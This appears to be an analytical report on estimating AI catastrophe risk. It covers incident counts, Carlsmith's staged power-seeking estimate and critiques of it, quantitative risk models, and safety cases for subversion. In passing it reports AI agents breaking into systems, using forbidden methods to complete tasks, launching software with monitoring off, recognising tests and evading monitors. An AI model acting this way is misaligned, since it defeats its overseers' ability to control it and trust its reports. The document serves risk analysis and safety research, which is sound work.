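Published counts of AI incidents vary widely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports covering the previous six months. These sources count different things, and OpenAI's reports are voluntary.

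None of these counts gives a failure rate, because none comes with the number of times the barrier was called on. Anthropic's review comes closest because it reports a total of 141,006 runs, but the failure rate depends on how many of those runs tested the model's restraint. Most probably didn't, because the model stayed within the exercise or had no open path out of it.

| Runs that tested the model's restraint | Share that ended in a break-in |
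|---|---|
| 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10 |
| 6 | All of them |

With the same six break-ins, training would look like an excellent barrier in the first row and useless in the last. To know which row is right, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which a model came across a real system and left it alone.

Developers can create demands deliberately by hiring people, or using other AIs, to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has warned that such audits do not show how often a problem occurs in real use, according to *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a December 2026 report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. The results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about how they would be graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

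Until better data exist, an analyst could borrow HSE's limit for an operator who responds to an ordinary alarm, and assume that a monitor and its staff reduce the risk at most tenfold. That reduction should apply only to activities that the monitor covers.

### Carlsmith's six stages

The best-known staged estimate of AI catastrophe is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 because they pursued goals nobody intended. Each probability below assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

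| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, very capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
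| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Safeguards enter this estimate at stages 3, 4 and 5. Stage 3 depends on how well alignment works, and stage 4 on whether developers test their systems and hold back the dangerous ones. Stage 5 depends on whether society can correct failures after AI has already done enormous damage, and so stop it from getting worse. Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that this correction fails, which leaves a 60% chance that it succeeds.

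| Chance that correction fails | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% |
| 70% | 9.0% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 0.5% |

The 12.8% in the first row is the risk before any credit for correction, but it still includes credit for the safeguards in stages 3 and 4.

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% and then divides it by ten because governments will react to accidents counts the reaction twice. To argue for 0.5% on these grounds, one has to claim that correction would fail only 4% of the time, even after the earlier safeguards have failed badly. Such cases probably involve weak institutions or unusually capable AI, which would make correction harder. But a trillion dollars of damage would give governments a much stronger reason to act than any AI incident has so far.

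The stages also share causes. A society that is good at correcting failures would probably be more careful about deployment too. If better institutions halved the probabilities of both stage 4 and stage 5, the total would fall to a quarter of its original value, or 1.3%.

The 2026 incidents are mostly evidence about stages 3 and 4, because models exceeded their instructions despite training and tests. The incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so they are only weak evidence about stage 5. The word "deployed" also needs a broad reading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so an analyst who takes "deployed" to mean "released to customers" would leave such cases out.

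### Does multiplying stages make the total too low?

In a 2021 review of Carlsmith's report, Nate Soares objected that estimates of this form tend to be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier called this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

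One surprising result doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. But a candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than the original 50%. People often forget this adjustment. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

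Small errors of this kind compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were a tenth too low, so that the 40% for stage 5 should have been about 44%, the correct overall probability would be 8.7% instead of 5.1%.

The reply is that the multiplication is sound. If each probability really is conditional on the earlier stages, and the analyst adds the other routes to the same outcome, the number of stages does not bias the estimate. The bias comes from the analyst's judgements, and a single overall guess has biases too. An analyst can easily give a high probability to "AI takes over" without considering what might prevent it, whereas listing the stages makes the analyst consider each barrier.

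The same bias can also make estimates of catastrophe too high. Suppose someone argues that humanity will survive only if four things go right, and gives each of them an 80% chance, which makes the chance of survival 41% and the chance of catastrophe 59%. If people tend to underrate each step in a chain, 59% is too high. An analyst can therefore check a staged estimate of catastrophe by also estimating the chance that the conditions for safety are met. If one method gives 5% and the other 59%, the analyst can learn more from why they differ than from either number.

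Soares's objection is a good reason to examine each of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities, but it does not show how much to raise the overall estimate. That estimate covers only AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes. The total risk from AI also includes misuse, for instance by terrorists, which requires a separate calculation.

### Quantitative risk models

Carlsmith's probabilities are judgements about very broad events. Analysts can go into more detail by modelling particular routes to harm, as engineers do for a petrol tank. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the research organisation SaferAI, defines risk modelling as two connected tasks. Analysts first set out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and then estimate how likely and how damaging each route is.

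They argue that most public estimates stop much too early. Developers measure what a model can do, but a capability score is only one input to a risk model, which should produce a probability and an amount of harm. Public estimates also tend to neglect how the steps depend on each other.

A simple example of cyberattacks illustrates both points. Suppose 100 criminals each attempt one attack a year on power companies, and 2% succeed. If a new AI model doubles each attacker's chance of success, there will be four successful attacks a year instead of two. Suppose filters then prevent 80 of the 100 attackers from using the AI. If all the attackers are equally skilled, the number of successful attacks falls to 2.4 a year.

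But the 20 attackers who get past the filters may also be the most skilled. Suppose that without AI they succeed 6% of the time and the others 1% of the time, which still gives two successes a year. If AI raises the skilled group's rate to 12% and the others stay at 1%, the total rises to 3.2. The filters then stop 80% of the attackers but prevent only 40% of the additional attacks. A capability score would show that AI doubles the success rate, but not how many of the additional attacks the filters prevent.

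Such a model needs the number of attempts, their success rate without AI, the effect of the AI, how well the filters work against different attackers, and the damage from each success. Crime records may supply some of these, and controlled trials can supply others. For the rest, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts in a structured way and reporting the uncertainty. A computer can then repeat the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values to show how widely the result varies.

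They also looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. They want the same for AI and call for research on provably safe designs, because current models are too hard to interpret to allow strong guarantees.

Even a good model covers only the harms its makers have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one group keep writing detailed scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their probability and cost. Writing the scenarios moves some events out of the unimagined category, though nobody can know how many remain.

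The detail could also distort the estimates. Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an event more probable when it is described in more detail. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues expect the opposite in some cases, because a detailed account of a far-fetched disaster shows how many things would have to go wrong. Keeping the two groups separate should help, since the underwriters have no stake in the story, but the detail could still influence them when they read it.

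### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs write them for regulators, and AI developers have started to adopt the idea. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it is not meant to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely each one is. They think risk models should provide evidence for safety cases.

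OpenAI says that outside researchers' assessments will complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one outside group, Apollo Research, will examine. The claims concern *subversion*, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. The second column below suggests what data each claim needs, and the third gives evidence from 2026 that makes the claim harder to establish.

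| Claim | Data it needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of what training rewarded | OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Test results, and evidence that the model behaves the same outside tests | GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor |
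| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Complete logs and the number of tasks | Some agents launched software with monitoring off |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Trials with known cases of subversion, and the share that monitors caught | GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests |

These difficulties reduce the confidence each claim deserves, but none of them shows that a model has attempted subversion. Agents that used forbidden methods to complete a task were cheating, which is different from secretly opposing their developers.

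The claims also depend on each other. Suppose a model has attempted subversion 20 times. If monitors catch 95% of attempts, the logs will almost certainly contain at least one, but if monitors catch only 5%, there is a 36% chance that the logs contain none. A clean record is therefore good evidence only if the last claim in the table is true. An analyst should not multiply the four claims' chances of being wrong as if they were independent.

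Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that an argument is flawed also applies to safety cases. If a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed and the risk is really 1 in 100, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. If outside researchers with full access looked hard for a flaw and found none, and this lowered the chance of one to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1 in 91,000.
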